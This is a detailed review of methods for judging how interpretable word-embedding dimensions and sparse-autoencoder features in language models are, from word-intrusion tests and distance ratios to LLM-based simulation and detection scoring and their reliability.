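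Human ratings did hardly better than the formulas on single topics, because rating a list and finding an intruder are different tasks. Lau and colleagues give the example "business, company, corporation, cluster, loch, shareholder". People rated the topic as highly coherent, but only a quarter of the judges found the intruder, because "loch", a stray word in the topic itself, distracted the rest. With "choice, count, give, i.e., simply, unionist", every judge found the intruder, although people who saw the list without it rated the topic as close to meaningless. A single intrusion question can therefore make a dimension look better or worse than it is.

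Lau and colleagues validated these measures on the three older kinds of topic model that Chang and colleagues had tested. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle and colleagues (2021) compared automatic coherence with human ratings and intrusion tests on newer neural topic models as well. The automatic scores showed differences between models that the human judgements did not. A formula that matches human judgement for one family of models may not match it for another, and the dimensions of a word embedding differ more from the 2009 topics than the topics of neural models do.

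### Measuring distances inside the embedding

Sun, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Sparse Word Embeddings Using l1 Regularized Online Learning*, proposed DistRatio, an interpretability score that needs no reference text. They introduced it "to get rid of human evaluation", and Park and colleagues and Xia and Zhu later used distance ratios based on it. Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to build the L1 penalty into word2vec's training instead of sparsifying the finished vectors. Ordinary training makes many small, noisy updates that keep moving values away from zero, so they used an algorithm that averages the updates and sets a value to exactly zero when the average is small. The resulting 300-dimensional vectors were 90 per cent zeros and did as well as dense ones on average in tests of word similarity and analogy.

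For a dimension with top words w₁ to wₖ and an intruder b, the ratio is

[(1/k) Σⱼ d(wⱼ, b)] / [(1/(k(k − 1))) Σ d(wⱼ, wₗ)],

where d is the distance between two word vectors and the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different top words. DistRatio is the average over all dimensions. (Xia and Zhu's printed equations attach the names of the two distances the wrong way round, but their text describes them correctly.)

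The four words rotated at the start of this report show how DistRatio works. Before the rotation, the top two words of dimension 1 are cat and dog, which are 0.1 apart. The intruder, Paris, is 1.38 away from them on average, so the ratio is about 14. After the rotation, the top two words of dimension 2 are cat and Paris, which are 1.41 apart. The intruder, London, is 0.72 away from them on average, so the ratio is only about 0.5. The rotation changes which words appear together but not the distances between them. DistRatio therefore changes under rotation, unlike Zobnin's total, which stays the same.

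DistRatio's weakness is that it takes its distances from the embedding being judged, so it measures whether a dimension agrees with the rest of the embedding, and only indirectly whether it makes sense to a person. If the embedding wrongly places "radcliffe" next to "algebra", a dimension with both words at the top still gets a good ratio. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* makes this objection to the scores of both Park and colleagues and Zobnin, arguing that they need not reflect human interpretation because they come directly from the embeddings.

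Sparse codes can also raise the distance ratio regardless of what the words mean. Suppose every word has exactly two active dimensions, each with the value 1. If two top words of a dimension share only that dimension, they are √2 apart. An intruder that shares no active dimensions with them is at distance 2 from both, so the ratio is 1.41. With ten active dimensions per word, the ratio is only 1.05, so the effect is serious only for very sparse codes. Sparsity alone does not explain the published scores, since SPOWV had more zeros than SPINE in Xia and Zhu's comparison but a lower ratio.

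Taking the distances from a second embedding trained on other text would remove most of the circularity. Coherence measures already do something similar by counting how often words occur together in a separate corpus. Lau and colleagues found that, for single New York Times topics, NPMI correlated with human accuracy equally well whether the counts came from the newspaper or from Wikipedia. Some dependence remains even with a separate corpus, because embeddings, like coherence measures, are based on which words occur near each other.

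### Looking the words up in a list

A list of categories made by people brings in human judgement without new judges. *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings* introduced SEMCAT, a collection of 6,559 words in 110 categories such as art, cooking and geography, based on word lists from an educational website. For a category with n words, the score of a dimension is

100 × (number of the category's words among the dimension's top λn words) / n.

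With λ set to 5, the program searches a dimension's 100 top-ranked words for the 20 words in a category. If it finds 8 of them, the score is 40. It repeats this for every category and for the bottom of the ranking, keeps the dimension's highest score, and averages these scores over all dimensions.

On this measure, 300-dimensional GloVe vectors scored 12.0 and random vectors 5.1. In a random dimension, the range that the program searches would contain less than 1 per cent of an average category's words. The random score is much higher because the program tests every category at both ends of the dimension and keeps the best of the 220 results. Dimensions constructed from the SEMCAT categories themselves scored 71.3, still well short of 100.

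A dimension can be coherent and still match no category. The SEMCAT paper concedes that people can group words in almost unlimited ways, for instance sun, lemon and honey by colour, or snail, tractor and tortoise by slowness. It argues that 110 categories are nearly enough, because GloVe's score rose more and more slowly as the list grew, from 8.4 with 30 categories to 12.0 with all 110. But the smaller lists were random selections from the full one, so their scores can show that another category of the same kind would add little, but not how much a missing kind would add. For example, readers can easily understand NNSE's dimension of pundits and forecasters, but a website for schoolchildren is unlikely to have a list of such words.

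The formula also penalises narrow dimensions. A dimension that picks out only ten kinds of hand tool scores poorly against a category of 90 tools. In *Imparting Interpretability to Word Embeddings while Preserving Semantic Structure*, Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018) therefore let n take any value from a small minimum up to the size of the category. With a minimum of 5, a dimension scores 100 if five of its top 25 words belong to one category.

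That paper also compares an automatic score with human judges on the same vectors, which is rare. Şenel and colleagues assigned each of GloVe's 300 dimensions a concept from Roget's Thesaurus, such as warfare or food, and added a term to the training objective that rewards high values for the concept's words on that dimension. Some words outside the concept's word group also came to rank high, such as "mujahideen" and "insurgency" on the warfare dimension. Five people then answered an intrusion question for every dimension of the ordinary and the modified vectors.

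| | Ordinary GloVe | GloVe with assigned concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Human intrusion accuracy | 28% | 71% |
| SEMCAT score, minimum of 5 words | 29.2 | 65.2 |
| SEMCAT score, minimum of 10 words | 19.2 | 45.9 |

The similarity between the first two rows is a coincidence, because guessing gives 20 per cent in the human test and changing the minimum from 5 to 10 words moves the SEMCAT scores by 10 and 19 points. With only two embeddings, the comparison shows that people and the formula agree on which is better, but not whether they agree about single dimensions. The thesaurus and SEMCAT are separate sources, but both list everyday themes, which favours the modified vectors in the automatic test. The human result does not have this problem, and it confirms that dense vectors of ordinary length can have readable dimensions if training gives each axis a theme. The modified vectors did about as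 well as ordinary GloVe on analogies and slightly better on word similarity.

A larger resource lowers the risk that a theme is missing. In *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings*, Balogh, Berend and colleagues used ConceptNet, a database of everyday facts, such as that a lemon is yellow and sour. They computed sparse codes with 1,000 dimensions from GloVe, then gave each dimension the concept with the highest NPMI, setting negative values to zero. NPMI measures the overlap between the words that ConceptNet links to a concept and the words for which the dimension is active. If 1 per cent of words are linked to the concept, the dimension is active for 5 per cent, and 0.4 per cent meet both conditions, the NPMI is ln 8 / −ln 0.004, or about 0.38.

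The method labels "maize, crops, wheat, grain" as "farm" and "farmer". It labels "porgy, tchaikovsky, bluebeard, falstaff, ariadne" as "greek mythology", although these words relate to opera. The dimension is coherent, but a score based on the label would count it as a failure. Much longer lists make such errors less common but contain more false matches.

Balogh and colleagues' second test uses no labels and instead counts the steps between words in ConceptNet's network. The top ten words of the farming dimension are 1.87 steps apart on average, compared with 3.96 for ten random words on which the dimension is zero. Top words were closer together than random ones in 66 per cent of the dimensions made by sparse coding, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the dimensions were meaningless. Some short paths run through the wrong sense of a word, such as one that links "trad" to "volcanologist"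 through music, rock and geology. Path length correlated moderately with label quality (−0.60 for sparse coding), but the paper includes no human judgments to show which measure is more accurate.

### Asking a language model

A language model can take the intrusion test without a list of permitted themes. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, which first appeared in 2022 and was published in 2024, Musil and Mareček gave the test to people and to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They compared raw word2vec dimensions with the components produced by independent component analysis (ICA), a method invented to separate overlapping voices in a recording.

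ICA first centres the word vectors and rescales them so that every direction has the same variance. It then searches for the directions whose values are distributed least like a bell curve. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so a direction far from one is less likely to be a mixture. Raw GloVe dimensions are consistent with this reasoning, since 255 of the 300 tested in the SEMCAT study were statistically indistinguishable from a bell curve. A direction on which most words are near zero and a few are far from it has a distribution very unlike a bell curve, so ICA can find something close to sparse dimensions without a sparsity penalty or extra dimensions.

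Musil and Mareček tested both ends of each of the vectors' 512 dimensions, which made 1,024 questions per embedding. Each question had four words from one end of a dimension and an intruder from the top tenth of another dimension.

| Judge | Intruders found, word2vec | Intruders found, ICA |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 205 (20%) | 205 (20%) |
| People, average of three | 317 (31%) | 426 (42%) |
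| GPT-3.5 | 292 (28%) | 467 (46%) |
| GPT-4 | 273 (27%) | 524 (51%) |

All three people found the intruder on 190 of the ICA questions and on 90 of the word2vec questions. They all chose the same wrong word on 82 and 120. (The paper gives 8 as the number expected from guessing in both cases. For wrong words it should be about 33, since there are four of them to agree on.)

The language models tended to pick words at certain positions in the list, whatever the words were. Musil and Mareček therefore asked each question five times, rotating the words so that the intruder appeared once in each position, and counted the intruder as found if the model picked it at least three times. A model that always chose the third word would be right once in five and never pass. This rule changes how the guessing line in the table should be read. A model that guessed afresh each time would pass only about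 6 per cent of the questions, while one that picked a word at random and chose it all five times would pass 20 per cent. The models' scores are thus on a slightly stricter scale than the human ones.

People and GPT-3.5 also saw different questions. People saw the four most extreme words, while GPT-3.5 saw five versions of each question, each with four random words from the top twenty. With the rotations, this comes to 25,600 prompts per embedding, far more than anyone would ask of human judges. Because of this difference, we can't tell from the scores whether people and models succeed on the same dimensions. As with coherence measures, the evidence is that people and models rank the embeddings in the same order.

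GPT-4 found more intruders than people did in the ICA components, but that does not necessarily make it a better judge of what people can interpret. One component has the top words "David, Copperfield, Archuleta, Beckham, Nalbandian, Plouffe", all names of people called David. Someone who has never heard of the tennis player Nalbandian may pick him as the intruder, while a model trained on vast amounts of text probably will not. A language model may also recognise an embedding's patterns because both learned from word patterns in text, which is a milder form of the circularity in DistRatio. Language models have since become the usual judges of sparse autoencoder features.

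### Components with only one meaningful end

The scores of 42 and 51 per cent are lower than the 70 per cent and more that SPINE and SPOWV reached in some tests, mainly because Musil and Mareček asked about both ends of every component, and usually only one end has a theme. If that holds for all 512 components, half of the questions have no sensible answer, and Musil and Mareček put the highest achievable score at around 50 per cent. Lucky guesses raise this limit somewhat, since a person who solved all 512 meaningful questions and guessed on the rest would reach 60 per cent.

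After correction for chance, the human scores are 0.27 for ICA and 0.14 for word2vec, or about 276 recognisable ends among the ICA components and 141 among the raw word2vec dimensions. If no ICA component has more than one recognisable end, people could make sense of slightly over half of the components, and testing only the more recognisable end of each component would have given an accuracy of about 63 per cent.

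Musil and Mareček assigned each word to the component on which it has its largest absolute value, and called a component one-sided if more than 70 per cent of its words had the same sign. They report about 361 one-sided components and 161 others, averaged over several runs. These add up to 522 instead of 512, so at least one figure is slightly off, but roughly 70 per cent of the components are one-sided. The more words were assigned to the positive or negative end of a component, the more often GPT-3.5 found the intruder for that end (correlation 0.65), which supports their view that the other components are mostly noise.

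In ICA, a component's theme can fall at either the positive or the negative end, so a program can flip signs to put every theme at the positive end. A component then behaves like a property that a word has or lacks. Multiplying a word's values on two components gives a high score to words that have both properties. In an embedding trained on fiction, the product of a sound component and an animal component is highest for "growl", "barking" and "purr".

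NNSE forbids negative values, so its one-sided dimensions might only reflect that rule. But most ICA components are also one-sided, even though ICA allows negative values, and Arora and colleagues found mostly positive weights without requiring them. Both results suggest that themes in word vectors tend to be present or absent rather than paired with opposites, and that non-negative embeddings lose little by excluding negative values.

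One exception is a component of an embedding trained on Wikipedia, which has "feminist, headmistress, abbess" at one end and "Jesse, Harold, Robert" at the other. A non-negative code would need two dimensions to represent that contrast, and it would not mark them as opposites.

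## 2021 to 2026: sparse dictionaries for model activations, judged by ratings and explanations

A word embedding gives a word the same list of numbers in every sentence. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes numbers called activations for each token, based on both the token and the surrounding text. Researchers who applied dictionary learning to these activations could keep the objective from the word-embedding work, but they needed other ways to judge the results.

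### From words to tokens in context

A judge now has to interpret tokens in context. Cunningham and colleagues found one feature for apostrophes before an "s", another for those in words like "I'll", and a third for those in words like "don't". A list of top tokens would show only apostrophes for all three, so a judge needs to see passages with the active token marked.

The ranking of examples has changed too. SPINE's vocabulary had 15,000 words, so anyone could list the true top four for a dimension. With activations, every new text supplies more examples, so a feature's top examples are only the strongest in the text searched. Cunningham and colleagues searched 50,000 fragments of 64 tokens each, or 3.2 million tokens, and skipped any feature whose activation varied within fewer than 20 fragments.

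There are also far more features to judge. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, and in May 2024 Templeton and colleagues presented an SAE with about 34 million, trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Asking three people one intrusion question per feature would take about 12,000 answers for the first and 100 million for the second.

### Transformer factors

Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, took their method directly from the word-embedding literature, citing Faruqui and colleagues, Arora and colleagues and a 2019 paper on visualising word embeddings. They call a model's activations "contextualized word embedding". They studied BERT, which computes 768 numbers per token at each of its 12 layers. They learned a single dictionary for all the layers by non-negative sparse coding, giving less weight to frequent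 words so that "the" and "a" would not dominate it. They named the dictionary's directions transformer factors.

To interpret a factor, they read the words on which it was most active, together with their contexts, and described the pattern. For ten factors they then counted how many of the 200 strongest examples in a layer fitted the description. Four of the ten were:

| Pattern | Layer 4 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 | Layer 10 |
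|---|---|---|---|---|
| African names | 99% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lists of nouns | 8% | 98.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Measurements converted in brackets | 0% | 0% | 64.5% | 95.5% |
| Institutions followed by an abbreviation | 0% | 15.5% | 39% | 63% |

The rising percentages suggest that BERT assembles some patterns over several layers. In the middle layers, the measurement factor responded to other kinds of numbers and brackets, such as football scores. But Yun and colleagues chose which factors to list, and the percentages cover only the strongest examples, so the percentages don't show what share of all factors is interpretable or what a factor does when weakly active.

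Yun and colleagues ran two further experiments that went beyond the top examples. One tested a factor that seemed to detect "left" as a verb, as in "he left the country". They took sentences containing "left" from the Brown corpus, in which annotators had marked each word's part of speech, and used the factor's activation in layer 4 to predict whether "left" was a verb. The predictions reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 96.5 per cent, compared with 96.3 for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. This is strong evidence for that interpretation of the factor, because the test used the factor's whole range of values and labels that other people had assigned. However, the test covered only one word, while the BERT model had been trained to label all words.

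In the other experiment, they edited a passage that strongly activated a factor described as "consecutive adjective". The factor's activation was 9.5 on the original, a review calling an album "exhilarating, ecstatic, thrilling, fun". It was 9.2 with other words of praise, 8.2 with negative adjectives, 6.2 with neutral ones such as "electronic", and zero on an unrelated sentence. The factor therefore responds more to adjectives that express an opinion than to neutral ones, a distinction the description leaves out.

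Cunningham and colleagues mention work by Yun and colleagues as one of the few earlier attempts to learn sparse dictionaries from a trained model. But they cite no paper on word embeddings, and they trace the technique to research on the visual cortex. They did not use the word-intrusion test, and neither did the other SAE studies of 2023 and 2024 described below, which relied on ratings and written explanations.

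### Why top examples came to be distrusted

Also in 2021, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues published *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences in one dataset that most strongly activated a neuron and often found a clear theme. In another dataset, the same neuron's top sentences could have a different but equally clear theme. The same happened with directions that combined several neurons. The researchers attributed the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common datasets each covering only a small part of the sentences that English allows.

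A theme can come from the text as well as from the model. If a neuron responds to several kinds of sentence but a collection contains only one of them, its top examples will look uniform. The examples that Yun and colleagues print appear to come from encyclopaedia articles, since they are full of football seasons, hurricanes and the openings of biographies. Yun and colleagues report no search in other kinds of text.

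Top examples are also a tiny part of a feature's activity. A feature that is active on 1 per cent of 3.2 million tokens has 32,000 active examples, and the top 20 are about 0.06 per cent of them. The rest could be about something else, as with the residual-stream coordinate that responds most to apostrophes. Researchers therefore drew examples from the whole range of activation, and some also tested features on several text collections.

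### Rating features by hand

Bricken and colleagues compared ratings of SAE features and neurons. One of them read examples drawn evenly across the range of activation, without knowing whether they belonged to a feature or a neuron. He scored his confidence in an interpretation, how consistently the examples fitted it, how specific it was, and whether it explained the tokens that the feature made more likely. The median total, out of a maximum of 14, was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. A score of 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

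The gap is large, and drawing examples from the whole range answers much of the objection to judging features by their top examples. But the rating came from one person, who had helped build the SAE and might have recognised what its features typically look like. The model was also tiny, with a single layer.

Two papers from Google DeepMind in 2024 used several raters to compare SAE designs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the Gated SAE, which decides separately whether a feature is active and how active it is, to avoid the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes. Raters saw features in random order without knowing which SAE they came from, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether each was interpretable. They rated 150 features from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B, and found Gated features about as interpretable as those of a standard SAE. In the second paper, Rajamanoharan and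 colleagues introduced the JumpReLU SAE, which sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature. Raters again found little difference in interpretability between its features and those of two rival designs.

If a few hundred "yes", "maybe" and "no" answers show no difference between designs, the designs could be equally good, or the ratings could be too coarse to separate them. Ratings also have no wrong answers, so someone who sees a theme that isn't there can call the feature interpretable, a mistake that an intrusion test would expose. Lau and colleagues had already seen ratings and intrusion tests disagree on topic models.

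### Explaining a feature and simulating it

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, automated the work with a language model. They studied neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model, not SAE features. GPT-4 read examples of a neuron's activity and wrote a description. A model then used the description to predict the neuron's activation on every token of new text. In this method, called simulation scoring, the explanation score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

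OpenAI wrote in the project's announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that GPT-4's explanations were worse than those of people. About 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons, or 0.3 per cent, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) then tested the method's highest-confidence explanations. The researchers checked whether a neuron was active on all and only the inputs that its explanation covered, and whether changing the neuron changed how the model handled the concept. Even these explanations had high error rates, and changing the neurons had little or no effect on how the model handled the concepts.

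Cunningham and colleagues used the same method for SAE features. They rescaled each feature's activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and GPT-4 described the feature after seeing five of the 20 text fragments that activated it most strongly. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict activations on ten other fragments, five strongly activating and five random, so each score is based on 640 tokens. The researchers used GPT-3.5 rather than GPT-4 for this step because OpenAI did not provide the GPT-4 token probabilities that the scoring required.

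The first five features of one SAE, in the arbitrary order of its dictionary, received these descriptions and scores:

| Description by GPT-4 (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| the letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| the number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
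| legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The feature that looks least like a single concept scored highest. Simulation scoring measures how well a description predicts a feature's activity, and a description may list several unrelated things. An accurate description of a polysemantic feature can therefore score higher than a vague description of a coherent one. The legal feature's description seems to have predicted poorly which words in a legal text would activate it, although the feature sounds easy to interpret.

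Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features per method from the six-layer model Pythia-70M, using SAEs, principal component analysis, independent component analysis (ICA), random directions and the original coordinates. SAE features scored clearly highest in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA by layer 4 and hardly better than the alternatives in the last layer. ICA, which looks for directions whose values are far from a bell curve, was the best of the other methods. As in Musil and Mareček's word-embedding experiments, it achieved part of what a sparse code achieves. The original coordinates were no more interpretable than random directions.

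The decline in later layers may reflect the test as much as the features. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that features near the output are easier to understand from their effect on the model's predictions, which the explaining model was not given. For example, one feature in the last layer makes the model more likely to predict closing brackets. It activates on the varied text inside brackets, so someone who reads only that text could easily miss what the feature does.

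Half of the scored fragments were strong examples, so they were easy to tell from the random ones. When Cunningham and colleagues scored on random fragments alone, the correlations were much lower for every method, though SAE features still scored highest. They consider random fragments the better test in principle, but a sample of ten rarely contains a strong activation unless the feature is very common.

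This mixture of strong and random text also favours descriptions that are too broad. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word stop" is too broad, and "stop after don't" is too narrow. Suppose that five of the 640 scored tokens are active, one in each strong fragment. Three follow "don't" and two follow "won't", and the random fragments do not contain "stop". The broad description predicts all five activations with no false positives, so its correlation is 1. The narrow one predicts three of the five, and its correlation is about 0.77. Only text containing "stop" in other positions would show that the broad description is wrong.

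### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the judge has to predict a value for every token. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues proposed tests that use less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the judge reads a description of a feature and several passages, then decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in the passages are marked, and the judge decides whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

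*C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a complete detection prompt for a feature that GPT-5-mini, or a similar model, had described as responding to words for round or circular shapes. The table below uses four passages from that prompt. The feature's activity and the judge's probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Passage (shortened) | Feature active? | Judge's probability | Judge's answer | Correct? |
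|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a circular polished silver bezel" | yes | 0.95 | active | yes |
| "two big round holes" | yes | 0.90 | active | yes |
| "The eleventh round of 2020 Monster Energy" | no | 0.60 | active | no |
| "getting the right mindset to succeed" | no | 0.05 | inactive | yes |

The judge is right about three of the four passages, so the detection score is 0.75. With two active and two inactive passages, guessing would give 0.5. Some studies instead report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the share of active–inactive pairs in which the judge gave the active passage the higher probability. Both active passages rank above both inactive ones, so the same answers give an AUC of 1. A fuzzing question might show the first passage with "silver" marked instead of "circular", and the right answer would be no.

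SAEBench, a collection of SAE tests that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues released in 2025, made detection a standard measure. One language model writes a description and another predicts which held-out passages activate the feature. Wang and colleagues give the score as

score = (1/M) Σₘ 1(ŷₘ = yₘ),

where M is the number of passages, yₘ is 1 if the feature is active in passage m and 0 if not, and ŷₘ is the judge's prediction. They call it average precision, but the formula is plain accuracy.

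Accuracy depends heavily on how many passages are active. In Jin and colleagues' prompt, six of the 15 passages contain "round" or "circular". If those are the active ones, a judge who answered "None" to every question of this kind would be right 60 per cent of the time without reading the description. Jin and colleagues report average scores of 0.88 to 0.92 for five SAE designs. With 60 per cent as the baseline, the correction used earlier for word-intrusion tests lowers that range to about 0.69 to 0.81. NNSE also scored 92 per cent in the 2012 intrusion test, but the correction lowered its score only to 0.91, because guessing there succeeds only one time in six.

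Detection also differs from the intrusion test because the judge is given a label and checks whether it fits the passages, as Templeton's crowd workers could when they saw a hint. The judge doesn't have to notice what the active passages have in common. The inactive passages are usually random, so the judge rarely sees a near miss like the motor race. A description that is too broad can therefore score well in detection for the same reason as in simulation.

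### Checking the model judge against people

Most of the recent scores come from a language model, so their value depends on whether people would answer the same way. Jin and colleagues asked three people recruited at a university, with high-school-level English, to repeat the whole procedure for 30 features of Gemma-2-2B. Each person wrote a description of every feature from its active examples, then judged 15 new passages per feature, for a total of 450 predictions each.

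| | Same answer as GPT-5-mini | Correlation of feature scores |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 97.8% | 0.74 |
| Person 2 | 96.7% | 0.63 |
| Person 3 | 97.6% | 0.86 |
| Average | 97.3% | 0.74 |

Each person disagreed with the model on only 10 to 15 of the 450 passages. This agreement is far above chance, since two judges who each called 40 per cent of the passages active at random would agree on only 52 per cent. The correlation is lower because most features score near the top. When a feature's score is based on 15 passages, one different answer moves it by almost 7 points, which is enough to reorder features with similar scores. GPT-5-mini is therefore a good substitute for these three people in judging passages, but a less certain one in ranking features.

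The agreement also suggests where the errors come from. If the 30 features were typical, GPT-5-mini was wrong on about 8 per cent of the passages, or 36 out of 450. Nobody disagreed with it on more than 15, so each person must have made at least 21 of the same mistakes. People and model had written their own descriptions from the same kind of examples, so the shared mistakes probably arose because the examples did not show everything that activates the feature. A better judge would probably not have corrected them.

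Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, had medical experts judge SAE features. Their SAE takes as input the embeddings of whole medical questions and passages, which a search system uses to match questions to passages. This input is closer to a word embedding than to the activations of single tokens. The SAE has 3,072 features, of which 64 are active for each text. Five experts read a feature's description and a passage and rated from 1 to 4 whether the feature would be active. They judged 30 passages, and the described feature was active in half of them. After averaging the five ratings, Bouchacourt and Brison counted 27 of the 30 passages as correctly classified. In the other three, the feature was active but the experts missed it. The average rating had a correlation of 0.81 with whether the feature was actually active.

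These 30 features were a random half of the 60 with the highest automatic scores. The result confirms that when the model judge rates a description very highly, experts can usually apply it too. It gives no estimate for the other 3,012 features, and it can't show whether experts would understand some features that the model judge scored low. Testing that would have required features from the whole range of scores. Even for the top 60, the sample is small, and 27 correct answers out of 30 are compatible with a true accuracy between about 74 and 97 per cent.

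The passages also made the task easier. Bouchacourt and Brison counted a passage as active only if the feature was among its 20 strongest, and as inactive only if the feature was at zero, which leaves out the weakly active passages that are hardest to classify. The model judge did much worse on a wider set of features chosen without the selection. Its predictions correlated with the truth at 0.44 on the collection used for training and at 0.23 to 0.33 on five others. Part of the gap comes from the judge, a small model whose predictions were seldom above 0.1, and part from averaging five people, so the figure of 0.81 should not be taken to show that people judge better than the model.

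Bouchacourt and Brison also compared three ways of telling the model judge what a feature means. They gave it a written description, a list of words that are unusually frequent in the texts that activate the feature (such as "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts"), or examples of those texts.

| Text collection | Written description | Word list | Example texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CURE (used for training) | 0.440 | 0.439 | 0.308 |
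| MIRIAD | 0.334 | 0.313 | 0.216 |
| NFCorpus | 0.257 | 0.236 | 0.190 |
| Biology | 0.226 | 0.235 | 0.142 |

For features of this kind, the plain word lists used in the earlier literature did about as well as descriptions written by a language model, and both did clearly better than examples. Word lists would probably do worse for features that depend on word order or token position, like those for apostrophes.

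### How far the procedure moves the scores

A detection or simulation score depends on many choices besides the SAE, including the text collection, the examples, the model that writes the description and the exact wording. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied these four choices one at a time in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, using about 250 features per experiment from SAEs for Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity, with Gemini Flash as the judge throughout. Purity is high when a feature's strongest activations all fall on examples of the described concept.

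To find out whether a feature keeps its score when one choice changes, they used the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features),

where the variance within features is the variation in one feature's score from one condition to the next. An ICC of 1 means that every feature keeps its score, and an ICC near 0 means that the differences between features are no larger than the noise. The usual convention treats values below 0.5 as poor. The results for Pythia-160M were:

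| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random sample of active examples | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Rewording a description hardly changes its simulation and detection scores, as one would hope, but drawing a new random sample of active examples from the same text almost completely reorders the features. On both models, the ten features with the best simulation scores in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another little or no more than random selection would produce. The "most interpretable" features from a single run are therefore largely ones that scored well by chance. The 60 top-scoring features in the medical study may include some of these chance results,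 since each score there came from at most three active and three inactive texts per collection.

Changes between text collections are harder to interpret. A feature for programming code should score lower on Wikipedia. But scores also changed between the Pile and C4, two general collections dominated by web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores in one collection overlapped with the ten best in the other less than chance would predict. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that much of this variation is noise from the choice of examples.

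Their main claim is that these choices together account for more of the variation in scores than the design of the SAE does. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59 per cent of the variance and the design for less than 7 per cent. The design's largest share was 11 per cent, for detection on Apertus-8B, where the text collection accounted for 50 per cent. The size and direction of the differences between designs depended on the measure. A standard SAE and a Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, differed by 0.44 standard deviations in simulation and by 0.01 in fuzzing.

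The comparison of variances exaggerates the problem when scores are averaged over many features, because noise from random samples affects each feature separately and mostly cancels out. With 250 features, the error of the average is about 16 times smaller than the error of a single score. Van der Ben and colleagues report that averages were stable in most conditions. On Pythia-160M, the mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across the four text collections. The mean simulation score varied more, from 0.567 to 0.705, and a shift that affects all features at once does not cancel out. Two papers that use different text collections can therefore report different averages for equally good SAEs. A comparison within one paper is more reliable if every SAE goes through the same procedure.

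Even then, recent designs differ little. In Jin and colleagues' main comparison, their own method had the highest detection score, 0.924, ahead of three close rivals at 0.912 to 0.921. When they retrained those four designs five times from different random starting points, the apparent ranking disappeared, with all the averages between 0.930 and 0.931 and margins of 0.005 to 0.012. They claim only that their method leaves interpretability unchanged, which these figures support.

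The procedure also determines which features get a score. Requiring ten active examples per feature removed 51 per cent of the features in the Apertus-8B experiment. Published averages therefore cover the features that activate more often, much as Faruqui and colleagues' 2015 test covered the dimensions with the highest variance.

Scores for single features can be made more reliable by repeating the test with new samples and averaging the results. Under the standard formula for averaged measurements, a detection ICC of 0.18 rises to 0.75, the usual threshold for good reliability, after about 14 repetitions. On Apertus-8B, where the ICC for new samples was 0.07, reaching that threshold would take about 40 repetitions. Simulation had an ICC of about zero on both models, so no practical number of repetitions would rank these features reliably.

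## 2025 and 2026: the intruder test returns for SAE features

Simulation, detection and fuzzing all start from a written description of a feature, so a low score can mean either that the feature responds to unrelated things or that a language model described a coherent feature badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025) raised this problem in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, a year after helping to develop some of these methods. Choices made in writing the description, such as the wording of the prompt, can also change the score even though the feature stays the same.

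Paulo and Belrose also question whether an interpretable feature's meaning must fit in a sentence. People can recognise a pattern they would struggle to name. For example, one of Templeton's word dimensions had the top words "henceforth, herein, hereafter", and a judge could pick out a casual word added to that list without having a term for what the others share. Paulo and Belrose therefore call a feature interpretable if a person can grasp its meaning intuitively and so tell the passages that activate it from those that don't.

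Van der Ben and colleagues found that the random choice of examples adds more noise than the description, so leaving out the description removes only some of the noise. An intruder test also depends on which examples it draws and therefore needs many questions per feature.

### The link back to word embeddings

*From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) helped to reconnect research on word embeddings with research on language-model activations. Its table of earlier work includes four studies that used the word-intrusion test on word embeddings, and four studies of language-model activations, none of which used it. Paulo and Belrose cite the paper and credit a discussion with Klindt for starting their own study.

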